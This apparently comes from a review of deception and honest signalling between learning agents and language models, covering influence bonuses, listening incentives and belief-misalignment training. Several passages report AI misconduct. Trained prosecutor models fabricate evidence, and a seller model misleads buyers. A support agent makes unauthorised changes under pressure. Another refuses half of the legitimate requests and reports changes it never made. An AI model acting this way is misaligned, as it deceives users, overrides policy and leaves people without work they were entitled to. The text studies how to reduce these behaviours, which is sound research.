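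They also ran a simulation on a 10 × 10 grid. The receiver moves around the grid and wants apples, while the sender sees the whole grid and can only give advice. Before each game, the sender commits to a probability p of recommending the receiver's best move. Otherwise it recommends the move best for itself. The conflict between their goals is measured as an angle. At 0° both want only apples, and at 60° an apple is worth 0.50 to the sender and a diamond 0.87. At 90° the sender wants only diamonds, and at 180° it loses 1 for every apple. In a second version, the sender also asks for a share of the receiver's reward and gives no advice if the receiver refuses.

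The theory gives the lowest p that the receiver will accept:

p = (A − S) / (R − S)

where A is the receiver's reward from acting alone, R its reward from following its own best moves, and S its reward from following the sender's best moves. If the result is negative, the sender can set p to zero. A receiver that does well alone can therefore demand more honesty. The simulation tested this by letting the receiver see about 10% or 50% of the grid. Alone, it averaged −20.8 in the first case and 11.7 in the second.

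| Grid visible | Angle | Free advice: receiver | Free advice: sender | Priced advice: receiver | Priced advice: sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 | 6.3 | 78.5 |
| 10% | 60° | 11.0 | 49.4 | 3.8 | 50.5 |
| 10% | 90° | −6.3 | 47.7 | −3.4 | 34.8 |
| 10% | 180° | −6.2 | −35.4 | −8.4 | −33.9 |
| 50% | 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 | 20.1 | 81.0 |
| 50% | 60° | 43.3 | 18.2 | 23.6 | 34.0 |
| 50% | 90° | 35.3 | −3.4 | 20.2 | 6.5 |
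| 50% | 180° | 31.8 | −74.8 | 11.3 | −55.0 |

At every angle, free advice made the receiver better off than acting alone. At 60°, the receiver earned about four times as much when it could see half the grid, and the sender earned much less, as the theory suggests.

Contracts mostly moved reward from the receiver to the sender. This was clearest at 0°, where the sender had every reason to give honest advice for free but learned to charge heavily for it. The combined reward was lower with contracts at all six angles Sreenivas and Larson tested and at both levels of visibility, though some of the differences were small. A payment alone doesn't change the combined reward, so some of the loss probably came from games where the receiver turned down the contract and had to act alone.

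At 180°, advice that the sender could give without a penalty seems to have hurt the sender. Both agents' rewards are about 21 lower than the value of the objects collected, which suggests an ongoing deduction. If so, a receiver that could see half the grid collected about 33 apples alone and 53 with advice from a sender that wanted it to collect none. The sender would have done better by staying silent, but this version didn't allow that. Most of the difference between the two counts disappeared when the researchers gave the receiver a better search method.

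The better search method also protected the receiver from high prices. With 10% of the grid visible and no conflict, it raised what the receiver kept under contracts from 6.3 to 24.9 and lowered the sender's reward from 78.5 to 59.9.

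## Channels and training that favour cooperative communication

Fines, certificates and contracts change the payoff from lying. Designers of artificial agents can also choose how the agents learn, what channel they share and which partners they meet. For example, a training bonus for using the channel may help agents stop babbling without changing the payoffs of the game itself.

### Rewards for influence

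Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave senders a bonus for messages that change what others do. For a message m and one receiver, the bonus is

c = Σ p(a | m) log₂ [p(a | m) / p(a)], summing over the receiver's actions a

where p(a | m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a after the message, and p(a) is the average of that probability over all the messages the sender might have sent. The bonus is zero if the receiver would have acted the same way whatever it heard. Its average over messages is the mutual information between message and action. The sender trains on α times its game reward plus β times the bonus.

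Jaques and colleagues tested the influence bonus in two games in which agents gather apples and each can gain in the short run at the group's expense. Groups with the bonus collected more apples than groups that learned their messages from the game reward alone. In one game, the best version trained the messages only on influence (α = 0).

The bonus rewards help and manipulation alike, because its formula includes neither the facts nor anyone's payoff. Suppose the buyer in the original seller's game buys 90% of the time after "good" and 10% of the time after "bad", and the seller uses each word half the time.

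| When the seller says "good" | Influence bonus | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| When the item is good | 0.53 bits | 0.35 |
| At random | 0.53 bits | −0.25 |
| When the item is bad | 0.53 bits | −0.85 |

Jaques and colleagues argue that harmful messages would soon lose their influence. The receiver learns only from its own game reward and can ignore the channel, so it should keep responding only if the messages help it. In their games, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn the most, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.34. But these figures come from comparing 100 different training set-ups, and a set-up that trained everyone well could have raised both influence and reward. The researchers also note that their agents met repeatedly. The argument would not cover a single encounter, because a liar would have no later influence to lose.

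Under this formula, even a receiver that adapts perfectly appears to have limited protection. If the seller calls half of the bad items "good", the buyer can still follow every message without a loss. The bonus falls from 1 bit for honesty to 0.81 bits, but the buyer's gain falls from 0.5 to zero. The argument also offers the sender no protection. In the circle game with nearly opposite targets, the bonus would give the sender a reason to reveal its target to a receiver that would use the information against it.

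A bonus that required both sides to benefit would have to compare each agent's reward with what it would have received without communication. The sender's bonus could be proportional to the smaller of the two gains. In the seller's game, the smaller gain is 0.5 if the seller is honest, 0.25 if it lies about a quarter of the bad items, and zero if it lies about half. A fixed bonus given whenever both sides gain would work less well, because a seller could lie about 49% of the bad items and still leave the buyer slightly better off.

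Such a test would need the receiver's rewards, or a good estimate of them. The estimate could come from a form of "empathy" that Jaques and colleagues propose for future work, in which an agent simulates how its actions affect another agent's expected reward. The test would also need agents trained without the channel. Agents that have learned to rely on messages may do badly without them, which would make the channel look more useful than it is. The trainer would have to average the gains over many rounds, because a code can harm the receiver in one round and still help it overall, as in the mating game.

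### Incentives to signal and to listen

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that share a reward but fail to start communicating. They gave each side its own incentive. The sender's is

λH(m) − (H(m | x) − H_target)²

where x is everything the sender has seen and done. The first term rewards it for using all its messages about equally often. The second keeps its choice of message in any given situation close to a set level of randomness. Pure mutual information would push that level to zero, but the researchers found that this led to poor solutions, so they usually set the target at about half the maximum. The receiver's incentive is

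Σ |π(a | x) − π(a | x′)|, summing over its actions a

where π(a | x) is the probability of an action given everything the receiver has observed, and x′ is the same history without the messages.

In the first game, the sender saw one handwritten digit and the receiver another, and both earned a point if the receiver named the sum. In the second, one agent could find treasure in a set of tunnels but not reach it, while the other could reach it but was slow to find it. The table shows how many of 50 runs led to useful communication.

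| Added incentive | Digit sums | Treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

An influence bonus like the one in the apple games produced no successful runs in the digit task and no significant gain in the treasure hunt. Eccles and colleagues explain that when the receiver's behaviour is fixed, the most influential way to send messages is unrelated to what the sender sees. The table for the seller's game shows the same thing.

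In the treasure hunt, the researchers also replaced the finder's messages with a constant symbol that usually meant a particular tunnel. In a typical run, the other agent then reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101. This is good evidence that the agent was listening, but it went there whether or not the tunnel contained treasure.

In both games, the agents shared a reward. Eccles and colleagues warn that under conflict either incentive could make an agent easier to exploit, and the seller's game supports this. Suppose the seller says "good" or "bad" at random with equal probability. A buyer who purchases after one word and refuses after the other loses a quarter of a unit per item on average, but scores 1 on the listening formula. A listening incentive with a weight above 0.25 would outweigh that loss and keep the buyer acting on meaningless words. If the incentives are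 needed only to get the channel started, a designer could remove them once the agents are using it, but nobody tested this in the experiments described here.

### Rewards for a confident response

Because Spiegel and colleagues never ran the Signification Game without its entropy reward, what follows is inference from how the reward works.

Rewarding a signaller when its listeners respond confidently should help if they share a goal and hesitation harms them both. For example, a lookout's alarm is of little use if half-convinced listeners stay where they are. The reward gives the lookout a reason to make its alarm unlike any other call.

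Even a sender that shares the receiver's goal may learn to overstate what it knows. Suppose a scout thinks a bridge is safe with probability 0.7, and earns 1/H whenever the traveller makes the right decision to cross or stay, where H is the entropy of the traveller's choice. If the scout says "probably safe", the traveller crosses with probability 0.7. If it says "safe", the traveller crosses with probability 0.99. The stronger claim raises the chance of a right decision only from 58% to 70%, but it also lowers H, so the scout's expected reward rises about 13-fold. If a collapse is much worse than a wasted detour, the traveller would be better off with the cautious report.

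A logarithmic score avoids this problem. The scout's score is the logarithm of the probability with which the traveller chose the action that turned out to be right. "Probably safe" then scores −0.88 on average and "safe" scores −2.00, because the logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. But the designer can only use this score if they know afterwards which action was right for the receiver.

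When interests conflict, the entropy reward is higher for a convincing lie than for a doubtful one, which pushes a deceiver towards the signals that the receiver is least able to question. A buyer who purchases every item would give the seller the largest possible entropy reward, because the buyer's interpretation entropy is zero. The influence bonus at least gives no reward for a response that never varies.

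### Discrete, continuous and marked messages

Messages can be symbols from a fixed list or lists of continuous numbers. According to Lazaridou and Baroni, a continuous channel lets training signals pass from the receiver's network back into the sender's, which in effect makes the two agents one large network. Teams using continuous messages coordinated more reliably than teams using symbols. But the advantage may be small for agents that have already learned. In the predator-and-prey task of *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021), continuous messages were most strongly linked to what receivers did, but the link was nearly as strong for strings of bits.

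A channel that carries training signals is risky when agents have conflicting goals, because the sender can learn from those signals exactly how to change the receiver's behaviour. The main comparison under conflict is the circle game, where sending numbers lowered the total loss but sometimes left the sender worse off than if it had sent nothing. Few other tests exist, and the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) found only one work in which agents competed without any common goal.

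Another choice is whether to mark messages so that receivers can distinguish them from what they observe directly. In the earlier example of food that makes a sound, a receiver found the food half the time when it could not tell the food's sounds from a misleading sender's. If the sender's sounds were marked, the receiver could trust the food's sounds, guess whenever it heard the sender's, and find the food 60% of the time.

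Marks may also make cooperation harder to start, because a receiver that recognises the sender's first random sounds can ignore them. The sender then has no reason to choose its sounds carefully. This difficulty isn't always serious, since all ten of Cope and McBurney's reinforcement-learning runs succeeded even when agents could not copy the resource's signals.

The closest test of marking under conflict uses language models. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as customer-support agents. Company policy allowed them to change an email address only if a line from the system, separate from the user's claims, confirmed the user's identity. Simulated users then pressed for the change, for example by claiming authority or citing a source.

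Five of the models never made the change without confirmation, in 960 conversations each, and they accepted at least 98% of confirmed requests. Some of these models readily gave up correct answers to factual questions when a user objected. Ministral 3B made unauthorised changes in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely made unauthorised changes, but it refused half of the confirmed requests and in another fifth reported changes it had not made.

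A trusted, separate line can therefore coincide with strong resistance to manipulation. But the policy also told the agents to rely on that line, and there was no version without the line, so we can't tell from the results how much the marking contributed. The users also never tried to forge the line.

### Partners who have not met before

Successful coordination doesn't prove that two agents understand their signals the same way. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that took turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw a red or green light, and the receiver opened or closed a switch without seeing the light. The sender couldn't see the receiver's action. Both received a reward of 1 if the action suited the light and −1 if it didn't, but neither knew in advance which action suited which light.

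After 10,000 rounds, pairs earned the full reward in all 1,000 repetitions. In about half of them, however, the two agents gave the same signal opposite meanings. Suppose the switch should be opened when the light is red and closed when it is green. Agent A says "wib" when the light is red, and B opens the switch. B says "wib" when the light is green, and A closes the switch. Both act correctly because each has learned what the other means by the word.

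When a third agent joined, the average reward fell to 0.62 and recovered only to 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds. Pairs with a shared code adapted to the newcomer, but pairs with opposite codes did not. The newcomer chose its action from the word alone, so it could not interpret "wib" differently depending on whether A or B sent it.

Groups that started with three agents nearly always developed a shared code and later absorbed a fourth agent without lasting loss. Each agent had to send signals in a way that matched how both others read them, which is possible only if all three read alike. When two of the three never met during training, opposite codes appeared again, and the average reward fell to about 0.7 once those two began to interact. The same happened with four agents in two groups.

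Kondylidis and colleagues tested only agents with identical interests. When agents' interests conflict, a bad result with a new partner could come from deception or from a misunderstanding between agents that lack a shared code. Training at least three agents in every combination might help separate the two. If the agents learned a shared code, researchers could give a sender a new receiver and see whether the sender still misleads.

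### Training language models to mislead less

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a language model on how much it misled its listener over a whole conversation. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(1/n) × (Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ after| − Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ before|)

where n is the number of things the speaker says, φᵢ is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, and bᵢ is the probability the listener gives to it. A separate model estimates these beliefs for a naive listener who trusts nearly everything. Across 60 dialogues, the measure had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deception, the highest of the five measures tested.

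Because the measure sums over all the facts, a true claim can offset a false one. Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and a buyer initially gives each a probability of 0.5. If the seller claims both and the buyer raises each probability to 0.9, the error on the garden falls by 0.4 and the error on the garage rises by 0.4. The score is zero, even though the seller has misled the buyer about the garage.

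The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to play a seller who wants a buyer to view a house. The next table compares it with other models on that task, with misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B, developer's instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
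| Gemma 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 8B, imitating filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The headline reduction of 77.6%, from 0.49 to 0.11, compares the trained model with the instruction-tuned version. The reduction is 74% compared with the model from which training started. Abdulhai and colleagues say that task performance did not suffer significantly, but the average reward fell by about a quarter. Imitation of filtered dialogues roughly halved misalignment with almost no loss of reward, so it may be preferable for some uses. The comparison covers a single task, and the training used the same measure as the evaluation.

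Training on persuasion alone discourages cooperative communication. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of historical London trials to train a model as a prosecutor. The model had a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded for raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. After 100 training steps against a stubborn juror, who initially put the probability of guilt at 0.1, it invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one.

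After training, prosecutors facing the stubborn juror fabricated something in nearly every trial, compared with 73% of trials for models trained against a neutral juror. Stubbornness gave little protection, because the trained prosecutors still raised the juror's belief by 0.86. Though stubborn, the juror could not have been checking claims carefully against the record.

Fabrication, distortion and pressure were among the strategies most strongly linked with a larger shift in belief, but so was logical argument. Because the reward did not separate honest from dishonest persuasion, Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each type of dishonest or coercive strategy that a judging model found. The penalty cut the number of such strategies by more than half, and by 60% to 72% when the model had first imitated clean examples from a stronger model. Most of the reduction was in coercion, while distortion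 was harder to remove.

The penalty made the prosecutors less persuasive. Without the clean examples, training with the penalty increased the shift in belief by only 26% or 27%. Training on belief alone, with a different prompt, had increased it by 76% in one model and 132% in the other. The same model served as juror and judge, so a fabrication it could not recognise might have both persuaded the juror and escaped the penalty.

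Teaching the prosecutor to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at the recognition test, but it used as many misaligned strategies as before because its reward for persuasion had not changed.

### What scepticism costs the receiver

Blumenkamp and Prorok's teams learned to discount a liar from experience. Language models can receive an instruction to be sceptical instead, and Basta and colleagues measured what this does to honest corrections. They asked models factual questions, then had a user object. Some objections corrected a mistake and others attacked a right answer. Discrimination is

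d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is how often the model gives in when the user is right, F is how often it gives in when the user is wrong, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A model that gives in to 80% of both groups scores zero, and so does one that gives in to 20% of both.

The sceptical instruction told models to re-check an answer when challenged, but to change it only if the re-check or some checkable evidence supported the change. When users claimed authority, the instruction reduced Llama 3.3 70B's concessions to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced acceptance of valid corrections from 99% to 38%. If both errors are equally harmful, the instruction helps only when fewer than about 59% of these users' objections are correct.

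Of the three models, only Llama got better at telling correct objections from incorrect ones, and part of that gain may reflect how indiscriminately it gave in before. GPT-6 Luna, which could already tell them apart well, became more reluctant to accept any objection, correct or not. Ministral 3B gave in about as often as before.

A receiver could lose less honest information by judging each sender separately. *Under the Influence* (2026) proposes a "vigilance harness" for language-model agents that receive advice. Separate queries identify the action the advisor recommends, estimate how good the resulting situation would be, and determine what the agent would do without advice. A Bayesian model combines the answers and updates its estimate of the advisor's aims after every action, so a helpful advisor can keep its influence while a harmful one loses it. The method needs no feedback from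 the environment, but it depends on the agent's ability to judge where the advice leads. The buyer in the seller's game lacks this ability because only the seller can see the item.
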